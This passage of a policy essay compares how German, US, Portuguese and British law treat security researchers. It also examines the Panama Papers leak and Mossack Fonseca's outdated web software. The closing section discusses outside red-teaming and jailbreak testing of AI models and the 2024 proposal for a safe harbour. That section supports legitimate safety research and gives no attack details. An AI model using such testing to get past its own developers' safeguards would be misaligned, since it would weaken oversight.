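German law also makes it risky to report a flaw, because the report is evidence of the access. The offence is complete as soon as someone is able to read the data, even if he does not. The research service of the German parliament, the Bundestag (2023), writes that the law punishes hacking because the damage may be expensive to repair and an intruder may go on to commit other crimes. Those are good reasons to deter intruders, but the law also deters people who would have warned the owner. Petersen and colleagues write that many volunteers fear prosecution and so now report flaws through the federal cybersecurity office (BSI) or the Chaos Computer Club, a hackers' association. The extra reports strain both organisations.

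### American law: open gates and a promise from prosecutors

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the law at issue in the Uber case, covers people who exceed their authorised access as well as those who have none. The rule on exceeding access caused trouble for decades because prosecutors could read it to cover an employee who broke office rules on computer use. The Supreme Court narrowed it in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant in Georgia had used his own valid login to look up a number plate for money. The Court held, by six votes to three, that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database even though his reason was improper. It compared access to a gate that is either up or down, and said that a person exceeds authorised access by entering files or databases that are off limits to him.

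If a bad motive does not make access to an open database a crime, a good motive presumably does not excuse entry to a closed one. The argument in the German programmer's case would be about whether the database was open to him. His lawyers could say it was, since the vendor had supplied a working password that opened everything. Prosecutors could answer that the customer had a right only to its own orders. *Van Buren* does not settle this, because the Court did not decide whether only technical barriers can close a database or whether contracts and written policies can too.

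A Justice Department policy would have helped him more. In May 2022 the department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the act when the evidence shows good-faith security research. It defines this as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results mainly to make that kind of system or its users safer. The definition excludes people who look for flaws to extort the owners. Unlike *Van Buren*, the policy protects researchers who have no permission at all.

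But the policy is an instruction to the department's own lawyers and leaves the statute unchanged. A company can still sue under the same act, usually if it can show losses of at least $5,000 within a year, including the cost of investigating the access. State prosecutors can bring charges under state computer-crime laws. A later attorney general can withdraw the policy without asking Congress. Since the usual time limit for federal charges is five years, a researcher who relies on the policy today could be charged after it is withdrawn. She would have a good argument that the change was unfair, but the policy gives her no enforceable right.

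So the United States protects good-faith researchers fairly well from federal prison but much less well from lawsuits by angry companies. For many of them a lawsuit is the more realistic threat, because a company can sue without persuading any official that the research was harmful. Copyright law can add to the risk, as a later section explains.

### Portugal's conditions

Portugal instead revised its cybercrime law through Decree-Law 125/2025, which also put an EU cybersecurity directive into effect. Under the revised law, the state will not punish researchers for working without explicit permission if they meet certain conditions. Computer Weekly's *CYBERUK ’26* (2026) describes the main ones. Researchers may act only to find vulnerabilities and must report what they find immediately. They must avoid harmful methods such as installing malware or flooding a service with traffic to knock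 it offline. They must also respect the integrity of any data they reach and delete it within ten days after the problem is resolved.

A researcher can check most of these conditions before she starts, and most of them concern conduct, which a court can examine more easily than motive. Portugal's law allows for a researcher temporarily holding other people's data, whereas the German court in Aachen treated the programmer's screenshots as proof of his guilt.

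Under the deletion rule, a company could quietly fix a flaw, wait ten days and then deny that the flaw had ever exposed anyone. By then, the researcher should have deleted the records that prove it did. She would be wise to keep a description of the flaw, the dates and her correspondence, with no personal data in them.

The requirement to act only to find vulnerabilities could exclude the German programmer altogether, because his defence was that he was repairing his customer's software when he logged in. A Portuguese court might generously treat him as a researcher from the moment he noticed the problem. On a strict reading, though, someone who goes looking for flaws has better protection than someone who comes across one during ordinary work. Lawmakers probably did not want that result, and they could avoid it by protecting anyone who discovers a flaw by accident, stops, and reports it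 promptly.

### The British Act and the promised defence

Parliament passed Britain's Computer Misuse Act in 1990, after hackers got into a computer account belonging to the late Duke of Edinburgh. Section 1 makes it an offence to cause a computer to perform any function with the intention of gaining access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. Mondaq's *Computer Misuse And Hacking Offences* explains that a failed attempt is enough, and gives the maximum sentence as two years in prison. Permission to use a database may not cover every kind of information in it.

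The knowledge requirement in British law would have given the programmer a defence for his first login, since he could have believed that a password supplied to his client was his to use. That defence would have been much harder to maintain once he saw data about other shops' customers and carried on. British law would therefore have drawn the line in nearly the same place as the Aachen court.

Security companies have campaigned against the Act since 2020. In a survey that year by CyberUp, the group leading the campaign, 80% of security professionals said they worried about prosecution for doing their jobs. A survey by campaigners is weak evidence of how often prosecutions occur, but the fear of prosecution can be enough to stop research. Computer Weekly's *Computer Misuse Act reform to move forward in National Security Bill* reports that police came to the door of Simon Whittaker, a security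 consultant in Belfast, after someone wrongly connected his research with WannaCry, a worm that spread around the world in 2017.

In January 2025 the science minister, Patrick Vallance, rejected changes to the Act because he thought criminals could exploit them. Computing's *Government to reform Computer Misuse Act* reported that in December of that year the security minister, Dan Jarvis, promised a statutory defence, one written into the law, for people who find and report vulnerabilities responsibly. The following February another minister, Kanishka Narayan, told a parliamentary committee that the government was preparing a "limited defence" to the section 1 offence, and that a workable defence had to cover the whole economy, not just essential services. TheyWorkForYou's record of the debate, *New Clause 18* (2026), shows that opposition members then withdrew their own proposals, which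 would only have required the government to review the Act.

The King's Speech in May 2026, which set out the government's plans for new laws, included the reform in a National Security Bill. The Record's *UK moves to shield security researchers in cybercrime law overhaul* reported at the time that the government had not yet published a draft and expected to introduce the bill later in the year. No text seems to have appeared since. The National Security (State Threats) Bill, which became law on 8 July 2026, is a separate measure. According to MI5 (2026), Britain's domestic intelligence agency, it gives the home secretary powers against people who carry out hostile activity for foreign states.

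What people know about the planned defence comes mainly from unnamed sources who were briefed on it, so the details may change. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* lists these limits:

- The defence would apply only to researchers who face prosecution for scanning systems connected to the internet.
- They would have to stop as soon as they identified a vulnerability, without confirming it or judging its severity.
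- They would have to be British nationals with accreditation from the UK Cyber Security Council, which awards chartered status to security professionals.
- They would have to do the testing themselves and could not direct anyone else to do it.

Scanning usually means sending standard requests to many computers to see which services they run and whether any look vulnerable. Commercial services outside Britain already do this continuously, so the defence would legalise work whose results researchers can often buy. It would not cover the German programmer, because logging in to a database goes well beyond a scan.

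The duty to stop can also keep researchers from proving that a flaw is real, which companies often require before they act, much as Schneier complained in 2001. Companies would also receive many false alarms from unconfirmed scan results, since a scanner can report an old version of a program that the owner has already repaired. Following CISA's advice to do the minimum needed to confirm a flaw would protect the owner almost as well and produce a more useful report.

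The rule against directing others makes little sense in a profession where senior staff supervise juniors and automated tools. It is unclear whether a test run by an AI system would count as the researcher's own work. Later sections describe how quickly such systems have taken over the search for flaws.

The Home Office, which is in charge of the reform, replied that it values the security industry's input and will continue to refine the proposal. It said the bill would "balance supporting legitimate research with protecting national security". It did not deny the reported limits or defend them one by one.

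Some officials think the present system works well enough. After one researcher entered a criminal's network during an investigation, a senior police officer told the researcher not to worry because prosecutors would consider the public interest. This resembles the American policy but is less formal. A company can't show such a reassurance to an insurer, and a junior employee would be unwise to rely on one.

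Even a generous defence can only protect a researcher from conviction after a case has been brought. Police in Germany seized the programmer's equipment more than two years before his trial. British police might search a researcher's home in the same way while they decided whether to believe her. A defence would help her less at that stage than guidance telling police to check, before seeking a search warrant, whether she had promptly reported the problem to the system's owner.

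### Should researchers need accreditation?

Accreditation has some practical advantages. Police can check a register in minutes, and a thief cannot join it after his arrest. The body that keeps the register can expel members who behave recklessly. A researcher also knows in advance whether she is registered, while she can only guess how a jury would judge her intentions.

Government officials told The Record's sources that only about 300 people hold the accreditation. The British security industry employs nearly 70,000, so the defence would be open to roughly 0.4% of its workers. That figure is imprecise because many of the 70,000 never look for vulnerabilities, and perhaps not all of the 300 do. More people would probably seek accreditation if it carried legal protection. But the scheme would still exclude foreign researchers, however well qualified, and most academics, hobbyists and bounty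 hunters, who find a large share of the flaws that companies fix.

Critics call the requirement "pay to play". Jen Ellis, a policy consultant who advises the government, says it would "criminalise the individual, not the act". Her objection is strong, because two people could send the same harmless request to the same server and only the one without a certificate would commit a crime. A certificate also shows that somebody has studied or passed an assessment, which is poor evidence that they behaved carefully in a particular case.

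CyberUp proposes that courts apply four principles instead. The benefits of the activity must outweigh the potential harm, and the researcher must take all reasonable steps to minimise the risk. She must act honestly and with the clear aim of improving security. She must also be competent, which her qualifications and professional memberships should show.

The principles would cover far more research than the reported draft, but they give less certainty. A researcher has to weigh benefits and harms before she knows what she will find, and a court would weigh them again years later, knowing the result. The German programmer could cite revealing the exposure of almost 700,000 people as a benefit, but he would have to explain why he needed the screenshots. The fourth principle also revives part of the accreditation argument. If judges expect professional memberships, a talented student may be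 little better off than under the government's scheme.

It would be better to accept accreditation as evidence of competence without requiring it, and to rely on fixed limits like Portugal's for the rest. A court can tell whether a researcher installed no malware, copied only what she needed and told the owner at once, even if she was not chartered. Criminals could claim to be researchers under this rule too, but they would have to show that they reported promptly and handled the data carefully, which few thieves could do.

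### Does Germany already protect researchers?

CyberUp's April 2026 report lists Germany among eight places that have secured legal protection for security professionals. The programmer's conviction had become final with the Cologne ruling of July 2025.

The list may reflect a proposal that never became law. In November 2024, the German justice ministry (Bundesministerium der Justiz) published *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Strafgesetzbuches*, a draft that would have changed section 202a. Under it, access would no longer count as unauthorised if the person intended to find a security flaw and report it to the system's operator, the software's maker or the BSI, and if the access was necessary to find the flaw.

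The ministry included independent researchers as well as academics, because both find and report flaws. It did not prescribe a reporting route, although planning to publish the flaw on one's own website would not have been enough. It also considered the danger that intruders would lie about their motives, and answered that courts would judge intention from the surrounding facts, so a bare claim of good faith would not succeed. The draft raised the maximum sentence to five years for serious cases, such as attacks on critical infrastructure.

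The ministry said that researchers cannot just request permission because a system may have many owners, and a search for flaws seldom stays within one owner's part of it. Petersen and colleagues cite a study in which more than half of the people responsible for products never answered a request to test them. An independent researcher who made a similar attempt got a response rate of 15%, and only about 13% of those asked allowed an analysis without restrictive conditions. Under the present law, a researcher cannot treat silence as consent, even though it does not show that the owner objects.

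Patrick Schönowski of the Deutscher Mittelstandsbund, which represents smaller businesses, warns that uninvited hackers may alter or publish data, and that small firms may lack the money to fix a flaw. These concerns are a good argument for strict rules on data and patience with small companies, but a weaker one for prosecuting people who report flaws, since a flaw remains whether or not anyone reports it.

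The draft's wording might not have protected the programmer. If he opened the database only to repair an error, as he told the court, he did not enter it intending to find a security flaw. A court could also have found the screenshots unnecessary. It would be better to assess accidental discoveries by how the finder deals with the flaw afterwards, as Petersen and colleagues suggest.

The draft left section 202c, which covers hacking tools, unchanged. The ministry reasoned that somebody who prepares for lawful research is not preparing a crime. heise online's *The new cybercriminal law* accepts that this may be legally correct but calls for the law to be explicit, because many researchers misunderstand the provision. The worry is understandable, since a prosecutor in the Modern Solution case cited the programmer's decompiler as a sign of dishonesty, even though the Constitutional Court had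 held in 2009 that using a program is not punishable just because it could be used for crime.

The government that wrote the draft never got it beyond the ministry. The next government promised legal certainty for security research, but *Raus aus der Grauzone*, published by the German news site netzpolitik.org in August 2026, calls the promise no more than a vague statement of intent. Parliament began work on a cybersecurity bill in June 2026, but according to the Bundestag's *Regierungsentwurf zur Stärkung der Cybersicherheit beraten* (2026), that bill is about giving the authorities power to disrupt attackers' systems.

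German law is less restrictive than British law in one respect. Section 202a applies only if someone overcomes a security measure, while the British offence has no such requirement, so a researcher who opens a completely unprotected database may be safe in Germany and at risk in Britain. This difference supports the claim, which The Record attributes to the British industry, that Germany has a less restrictive framework, but not the stronger claim that Germany has already protected researchers. The industry also says that none of the less restrictive countries has reported trouble prosecuting criminals. Germany's experience is not evidence for that, because it has not yet tried an exemption.

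### The same facts under four laws

The table assumes that the programmer entered the database in each country, took the screenshots and reported the flaw promptly. Only the German result comes from an actual case.

| | Logging in with the password | Keeping the screenshots | Effect of a good motive | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | An offence, because any real password counts as security | Strong evidence of guilt | No exemption | Conviction and a €3,000 fine |
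| United States | Unclear, because the password worked but the customer's rights may not have covered other shops' data | Possible evidence for a charge or a lawsuit | Federal prosecutors should not charge good-faith research | Federal charges unlikely, but a lawsuit or state charges possible |
| Portugal | Allowed if he acted only to find vulnerabilities | Allowed until ten days after the fix, if he met the other conditions | Essential, but not enough alone | Protection for a researcher, doubtful for someone repairing a bug |
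| Britain | An offence if he knew he had no permission | Evidence that he knew | No defence yet, and the reported one would cover only scanning | Conviction possible now and under the reported draft |

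## The Panama Papers and Mossack Fonseca's weak security

The source of the Panama Papers gave journalists about 11.5 million documents from Mossack Fonseca, a law firm in Panama, whereas the German programmer had reported the flaw he found to the company responsible. Mossack Fonseca created shell companies, which usually do no business of their own and can hide who owns a bank account or a house. Nobody has established how the documents left the firm or whether the source worked there, though many security specialists assumed that an outsider had broken in because the firm's websites ran on badly outdated software.

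### From the source to publication

In 2015 an anonymous source using the name John Doe contacted the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung. When the newspaper asked how much data there was, Doe replied, "More than anything you have ever seen," according to WP Tavern's *Outdated and Vulnerable WordPress and Drupal Versions*. The data came to 2.6 terabytes and covered more than 214,000 shell companies. The newspaper shared it with the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), which coordinated more than 400 reporters.

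Doe had not planned this collaboration. In an interview published in OCCRP's *Panama Papers Whistleblower Speaks Out* (2022), Doe described approaching many journalists who were not interested, including some at the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*, and later contacting WikiLeaks, which never answered. The two newspapers declined to comment. WikiLeaks had published large collections of documents before, so the firm's lawful clients might have lost far more privacy if it had replied.

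The first stories appeared on 3 April 2016. Iceland's prime minister resigned, and Pakistan's later left office. By July 2022, governments had recovered at least $1.3 billion in tax. The reporting also suggested that Sergei Roldugin, a cellist and old friend of Vladimir Putin, held billions on Putin's behalf. This reporting became the main reason for sanctions against Roldugin after Russia invaded Ukraine.

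### What outsiders saw

Within days of publication, reporters and security companies were examining the firm's public websites. The main site used WordPress and the portal where clients read their documents used Drupal, both free programs for running websites. *Mossack Fonseca Breach*, by Wordfence, a company that sells security software for WordPress, gave the best-known account of how an attack might have worked.

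| Seen in April 2016 | Why it was dangerous | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| An old slideshow plug-in on the WordPress site | Strangers could use it to put their own programs on the server, and a working exploit had been public since October 2014 | Whether anyone did so at this firm |
| A client portal on Drupal 7.23 | Drupal's developers had issued 25 security updates since that version | Whether staff had repaired the worst flaws separately |
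| Webmail dating from 2009 | The firm used it for unencrypted email | Whether it was unsafe, since one WP Tavern reader insisted that Microsoft still supported it |
| Web and mail servers on one network | An intruder on the website might have been able to reach the mail | How well the firm had separated the machines internally |

The age of WordPress itself is weaker evidence. Forbes had reported that the firm's version was three months old. WP Tavern's reporter found a file on the site identical to one in version 4.1, from December 2014, and concluded that the software was much older. But one of her readers pointed out that sites on version 4.1 could receive security fixes automatically without moving to a newer major version.

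All these observations date from months after Doe contacted the newspaper. The outdated programs were almost certainly there in 2015 too, since companies rarely replace new software with old. But the protection around them had changed, as Wordfence noticed that the firm had put its main website behind a firewall only in the previous month.

### What nobody has established

Wordfence suggested that an intruder used the slideshow plug-in to get onto the web server and moved from there to the firm's mail. A day later, Wordfence's *Panama Papers* added that the intruder had probably taken the client documents through the Drupal portal. Both routes look possible. But email was the largest part of the leak, with more than 4.8 million messages, and a reader asked how access to one mail account could have exposed all the others. Wordfence had no evidence for an explanation, but answered that the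 account might have had wide access or that the intruder might have used another flaw in the mail server.

Wordfence also became too sure of its theory. The headline of its first post called the plug-in a "possible cause", but the conclusion blamed Mossack Fonseca's failure to update for the leak and the fall of world leaders. When a reader asked how to prevent such attacks, Wordfence recommended its own product, preferably the paid version. This commercial interest is a reason to separate the fact that the software was old, which anyone could check, from Wordfence's theory of how somebody exploited it. It does not make the theory wrong, and Wordfence also blamed Drupal, which its product does not protect.

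Mossack Fonseca said it had been hacked. According to Wordfence, one of Mossack Fonseca's partners confirmed this to the BBC, and the firm told its clients about unauthorised access to its mail servers. This is some evidence that an outsider was responsible, but "unauthorised access" could also describe an employee opening mailboxes without permission.

In the 2022 interview, however, Doe spoke of deciding to "compile the data available to me at Mossack Fonseca", which sounds like an employee or a contractor. Still, a person hiding from dangerous people has good reason to mislead. Wilgus (2016), who assessed companies' security for a living, left both possibilities open in *The Panama Papers, Mossack Fonseca and Security Fundamentals*.

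Someone could plausibly have copied 2.6 terabytes through a website unnoticed, although some readers of the WP Tavern article thought this impossible. Copying that much data in 30 days takes a steady 8 megabits a second, and over 90 days it takes less than 3. An ordinary office connection could carry this traffic, and a firm that neglected its software for years may not have been watching its network either.

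On 24 November 2026, a civil court in Panama ordered an insurer to pay three Mossack Fonseca companies about $32 million under policies that covered, among other things, computer fraud by outsiders. La Estrella de Panamá's *Tribunal condena a ASSA a pagar $32 millones por caso Mossack Fonseca* describes outsiders entering the firm's systems in March and April 2016. Süddeutsche Zeitung already had documents in 2015, so an intrusion on those dates cannot have been the origin of the leak, which the case leaves unexplained.

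### Taking the documents

Neither the firm nor its clients consented to the copying. If Doe worked there, the firm may have allowed Doe to read some of the files, but not to give them away.

The people at risk included clients who had done nothing wrong. Doe accepted that shell companies "are not illegal by definition", and a client may have a lawful reason for wanting one, such as keeping a home address from a stalker. Wilgus wrote that nobody knew what share of the firm's clients were legitimate. Doe and Doe's family were also in danger, and the firm's ordinary employees could lose their jobs whether or not they had helped anyone hide money.

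Doe arguably needed to copy more than a security tester would. A tester only has to show that a system can be broken into, but Doe wanted to show what the firm did, which required documents. Hidden ownership often becomes visible only when somebody compares emails, company registers and payments from several years. Doe also could not have sorted the collection alone, since reading 11.5 million documents at ten seconds each, for eight hours a day, would take almost 11 years. Still, a smaller selection about politicians and known criminals could have started the story without giving reporters the papers of people nobody suspected.

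In 2017 Doe also gave documents to Germany's federal police, who shared them with dozens of countries but gave each only the data about its own citizens. Media reports put Doe's reward at €5 million. Doe said only that the German government had broken their financial agreement. A payment two years after Doe first contacted the newspaper does not prove that Doe acted for money, but it makes the motive harder to judge.

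Doe is not known to have warned the firm. Coordinated disclosure would have defeated the purpose, because a firm with 90 days' notice could have destroyed its records. But if Doe got in through a security hole, that hole also exposed every client to thieves and blackmailers, and Doe could have reported it anonymously after copying the files. Nothing suggests that Doe wanted to make the firm's systems safer, so the leak was not a security test, and any defence of it has to rest on what the documents revealed.

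### Whistleblowing and civil disobedience

A whistleblower is usually someone who learns of wrongdoing through work and reports it to people who can stop it, so it matters a great deal whether Doe was an insider. An employee who sees a suspicious transaction already has grounds for breaking a confidence, while an outsider who breaks into a law firm on a hunch has none unless he finds them afterwards. Finding evidence of crime does not show that an intruder had good reason to look, just as Uber's contract could not authorise an earlier entry. An outsider could still have had some grounds beforehand, since Doe's statement of May 2016, printed in ICIJ's *Panama Papers Source Offers Documents To Governments, Hints At More To Come* (2016), mentions repeated fines and documented violations of regulations.

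People also expect whistleblowers to try their employer or a regulator before going to the press. Doe accused the firm's founders, so complaining to them would have been pointless. In the statement, Doe explained the decision to bypass officials by listing institutions that Doe believed had failed, including regulators, tax authorities, courts and the legal profession. Doe also described what had happened to earlier whistleblowers. Bradley Birkenfeld received millions for his information about the Swiss bank UBS but was also sentenced to prison, and Antoine Deltour was on trial for revealing secret tax deals in Luxembourg. These cases make Doe's fear of the authorities reasonable, but they don't show that every prosecutor and tax office would have refused to listen.

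Civil disobedience usually means breaking a law openly to change laws or policies, and accepting the punishment. Doe wanted policy changes, including public registers of who really owns companies, but acted in secret and called for immunity for whistleblowers, "whether insiders or outsiders".

When people break the law openly, a court and the public can question them. Doe defends staying anonymous by saying that the danger came from criminals as well as prosecutors. Daphne Caruana Galizia and Ján Kuciak, two people whose work touched on offshore money, had been murdered, and Doe expected some of the groups in the documents to exist for another 50 years. Nobody should have to risk being murdered to prove their sincerity. But Doe's anonymity means that nobody can ask Doe in public how the documents left the firm, whether anything is missing from them, or what the German police paid for.

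The demand for immunity is harder to accept. Doe wanted it for people who expose "unquestionable wrongdoing", but a source seldom knows in advance whether others will find the wrongdoing unquestionable. A thief could also copy any large database and hope to find something scandalous in it. It would be fairer to judge a source by facts that a court can examine, much as Portugal does with security researchers. These would include what the source knew beforehand, whether the source could have exposed the wrongdoing another way, how much the source copied and who received it. The choice of recipients would count in Doe's favour, but the amount copied would count against Doe. What Doe knew beforehand and what other options Doe had depend largely on whether Doe was an insider.

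### What the journalists published

The reporters had no more permission from the clients than Doe had, but there is no sign that they took part in the copying. They published thousands of stories but kept the full collection of documents to themselves. Compared with posting everything online, this greatly reduced the harm to lawful clients, whose letters and identity papers were of no interest to readers. It also made someone accountable, because Doe is anonymous, while a person wronged by a newspaper can identify it and sue.

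Letting reporters choose what to publish also has problems. The public can't check what they left out, and nobody elected them to decide which clients deserved exposure. They can also miss stories. In 2022 Doe said that many remained untold, including one about a trust that a consulting firm had probably set up for a drug cartel.

ICIJ and its partners refused to give the files to the police. Doe thought they were right, but predicted in the same statement that there would be thousands of prosecutions if investigators could read the documents. The refusal makes sense for reporters, because future sources would trust them less if they passed material to the authorities. Some of the governments that might have asked for the files also persecute their critics. Lawful clients also had an interest in keeping their papers from officials who had no reason to suspect them. But the refusal delayed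 German investigators, who had to wait until Doe approached them directly in 2017.

### The acquittals and the missing hashes

In June 2024, a judge in Panama, Baloísa Marquínez, acquitted all 28 people on trial for money laundering, including Jürgen Mossack. His partner, Ramón Fonseca, had died the month before. ICIJ's *Panama Papers trial concludes with all defendants absolved of money laundering charge* describes an 85-hour trial with 27 witnesses and more than 300,000 pages on file.

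Much of the digital evidence failed in court because of how prosecutors had handled it. They had submitted electronic records from the firm's servers on paper and without hash values, according to JURIST's *Panama court acquits all defendants in “Panama Papers” and “Car wash” cases* (2024). A hash is a short code calculated from a file. Changing even one letter of the file produces a different code, so an investigator who records the hash on the day of a search can later show that nobody has altered the evidence. Nobody can check a printed email this way. The court also found that prosecutors had not met the rules on chain of custody, the record of who held the evidence and when.

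The Panamanian lawyer Carlos Barsallo points out in ICIJ's *Panama’s new president labels Panama Papers a ‘hoax’ as experts voice concerns* (2024) that the authorities had obtained many of the documents themselves while inspecting the firm's offices. He called the result a blunder by the prosecutors. The case's failure therefore can't simply be blamed on Doe's copying. Leaked copies would have been even harder to use in court, because no known witness could explain where they had been. Investigators can use a leak to decide where to search, but they still have to collect their own evidence properly.

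Better handling of the computer evidence might not have changed the verdict. An appeal court upheld the acquittals on 10 August 2026, and La Prensa's *Tribunal Superior confirma el cierre de los casos Panama Papers* reports several reasons besides the custody of that evidence. The judges held that prosecutors had not shown that Mossack and Fonseca knew the money came from corruption in Brazil. Witnesses said the firm signed blank documents and skipped checks on its clients, but the court did not think this proved money laundering. It also held that selling companies is not a crime, even if a whole team does nothing else. In a separate case in 2022, a court had acquitted both founders and 37 others, according to ABC News' *Judge acquits 28 people accused in Panama Papers case*.

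These rulings weaken Doe's claim that the firm's founders and employees "did knowingly violate myriad laws". They do not make the reporting unjustified, because voters can have a legitimate interest in a leader's hidden wealth even if hiding it is legal. Some of the most important stories were about what the law allowed. But the defendants spent years under suspicion, and an acquittal does not fully remove it. Their lawyer, Guillermina Mc Donald, said after the 2024 verdict that "many lives were affected along the way".

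### Publishing weaknesses while they were still open

The specialists who examined the firm's websites in April 2016 had no permission either, but most of what they did was mild. Wordfence read a plug-in's version number, which the site displayed to any visitor, and compared it with a list of known flaws. It then showed that the plug-in was dangerous by demonstrating the exploit on a different website.

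One Wordfence reader went further and found a file on Mossack Fonseca's server that contained the names, email addresses and scrambled passwords of 17 account holders. He reported that most of the passwords were easy to recover, and Wordfence removed the details from his comment. He did not need to work on the passwords, because the fact that strangers could open the file was enough to prove the problem.

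Wordfence contacted the firm "as a courtesy" but published before receiving an answer, while the old plug-in was still installed. Wordfence thought the new firewall would block an attack. The next day it described a possible route to the firm's email and said the client portal was still running the vulnerable version of Drupal. WP Tavern also published the portal's Drupal version.

The case for publishing at once is that none of these flaws was new. Fixes had existed for years, as had public instructions for attacking the plug-in. The famous example also led other people to check their own sites, including one reader who searched all of his for the same plug-in and bought an update. Mossack Fonseca removed the plug-in after the post appeared, which is the effect Schneier expected from publicity, though Wordfence's private message may also have contributed.

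The firm still had secrets to lose, because reporters had received the documents but published only some of them. A second intruder could have sold the rest, blackmailed clients or put everything online. Such people could learn from the posts which weaknesses to look for at a firm whose files had just become world news. Wordfence recognised the danger when it removed the reader's details, explaining that it did not want to help cause another breach, whatever it thought of the firm's business. By that reasoning, it should also have waited before naming the flaws in the client portal. It could have warned WordPress users about the plug-in immediately, withheld the firm's remaining weaknesses, and given the firm's staff a few days to take the portal offline.

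### The duty to protect other people's secrets

Mossack Fonseca's clients paid it for confidentiality but could hardly inspect its servers. Wilgus found that its data security page mainly advertised encrypted connections and that it kept all its servers in-house. Encrypted connections protect data on its way to a client, but they don't fix a flaw in the portal that sends it. Because the firm ran its own servers, it could not leave updates to a hosting company.

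Wilgus wrote that even a basic vulnerability scan would have detected some of the problems, but it is less clear who would have acted on the results. He found few people on LinkedIn who had done IT work for the firm, and he suggested that a contractor might have built the portal without being responsible for maintaining it. A firm that orders such a system should name the person who will install its updates and keep client files separate from the public website.

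Nobody knows whether an insider or an outsider took the documents, so the case most strongly supports precautions that work against both. These are limits on what each account can open and an alarm when an account copies thousands of files. Up-to-date software would not have stopped an employee with a valid password.

Many people were glad that the firm's security was bad. A commenter on the WP Tavern article asked whether others weren't pleased that "the crooks who run and ruin the world" had gaps in their defences. Another reader compared the firm with BPAS, a British charity that provides abortions. BPAS had also kept confidential details on a neglected public website, and it received a £200,000 data-protection fine after a hack in 2012. The software failings were much the same, but hardly anyone would say that the charity's clients deserved exposure. A firm can't leave only its dishonest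 clients' files unprotected, so its duty to secure files can't depend on what the public thinks of its clients.

Good security at Mossack Fonseca would probably have kept some serious wrongdoing hidden, which is a real objection to praising confidentiality. The public registers Doe proposed would be a better way to reveal who owns companies than weak security. Anyone could look up a company's owner without seeing the owner's passport or letters to a lawyer. Registers would also cover companies at firms that nobody hacks. Owners could file false information, however, so officials would have to check the entries.

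The people who received copies also took on the firm's duty to protect the files. The files could now leak from any newsroom or police force that held them, none of which the lawful clients had chosen. Those clients also get nothing from the insurance judgment, which awards the firm's own companies about $15.2 million in cover. Most of the remainder is interest that built up after the insurer refused to pay in July 2016. Crítica's *Juzgado condena a ASSA a pagar $32 millones* (2026) describes the judgment as a first-instance ruling, so a higher court may still change it.

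## Outside researchers and AI models: the proposal for a safe harbour

Outside researchers have found many of the known weaknesses in large AI companies' models, often while breaking the companies' rules. To learn whether a chatbot will help a fraudster, a researcher has to ask it for help with fraud, which the terms of her account usually forbid. In 2024, a group of researchers asked AI companies for a safe harbour to protect such work from lawsuits and account closures. Some companies now pay for reports of unsafe behaviour, but the main programmes for the most dangerous flaws require secrecy in return.

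### Why models are harder to test than software

A Project Zero researcher can examine a browser on her own computer, but most leading AI models run only on their developers' servers, so an outside tester needs an account, which the developer can close. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) noted that the terms of most popular systems prohibited the kind of testing used in much published research on jailbreaks. Outside researchers had concentrated on models from Meta and OpenAI. Meta let people download Llama 2 and run it themselves, so account bans couldn't stop them, while OpenAI's models were widely used and its enforcement was often lax.

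Results are also harder to confirm, since a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next and its developer can change it without telling anyone. A refusal is ambiguous because it may come from a filter on the question, the model or the website that displays the answer. A tester who reports a flaw may later find it gone without knowing whether anyone fixed it.

The same flaw often appears in several companies' models. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (2026) that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more of filling in forms.

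Many AI failures don't fit the channels for reporting security flaws. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice has not let anyone into a computer, so the staff of an ordinary bug bounty may reject the report. The US Justice Department has promised not to prosecute good-faith security research, but Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal officer, says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the promise "doesn’t necessarily apply to all AI research".

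### What researchers asked for in 2024

Longpre and colleagues compared seven developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. None fully protected research into unsafe behaviour. Anthropic and Meta had safe harbours for security research only, and each kept the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. After reading a draft of the paper, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety, though the limits remained unclear. Cohere permitted adversarial tests if testers reported harmful output immediately, but had no safe harbour.

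The comparison also covered what happens to people accused of breaking the rules. Only OpenAI and Anthropic described in detail how they enforced their policies. Only Google and Inflection gave users some reason for a block. OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney were the only companies to offer an appeal, and no company did all three.

The researchers knew of colleagues who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney during research in the public interest. They kept most of the details confidential, so readers can't judge how often this happened or whether the companies had good reasons. In one public case, Midjourney repeatedly suspended Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the paper, without warning or explanation while he was investigating whether its image generator copied existing pictures. Midjourney also warned users in its terms that if they knowingly infringed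 copyright at its expense, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

Much of the other evidence comes from informal conversations among the authors and their colleagues. Some had chosen tamer subjects to avoid trouble, for example by testing text instead of images. The authors admit that these conversations left out anyone the rules had deterred completely, so we can't tell from this evidence how much research the rules prevented.

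The paper proposed that companies make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue researchers who followed its disclosure policy, and would waive any terms of service that prohibited their tests. Under a technical safe harbour, it would try not to penalise these researchers' accounts, would offer an appeal, and would restore any account it had closed wrongly. In return, researchers would stay within the policy's scope, leave other people's data alone, and keep the details of a flaw confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. An essential part of the proposal was that the company would not be the only judge of good faith.

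Neither promise would cover crimes, and in some countries it is illegal to make a model produce certain images even for a test.

In a talk also called *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre said that about 350 researchers had signed an open letter supporting these ideas.

### Could misusers claim protection?

A person who asks a chatbot about poisons may be a toxicologist, a tester or a poisoner, and all three may type the same words. Developers worry that if a safe harbour requires them to leave testers alone, poisoners will claim to be testers.

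Longpre and colleagues answer that protection would depend on what people did, not on what they called themselves. Anyone seeking it would have to show afterwards, in court if necessary, that they had followed the rules. A person who used the dangerous material, or never reported the flaw, would not be protected. Longpre and colleagues therefore argue that a legal safe harbour would give misusers nothing they don't already have.

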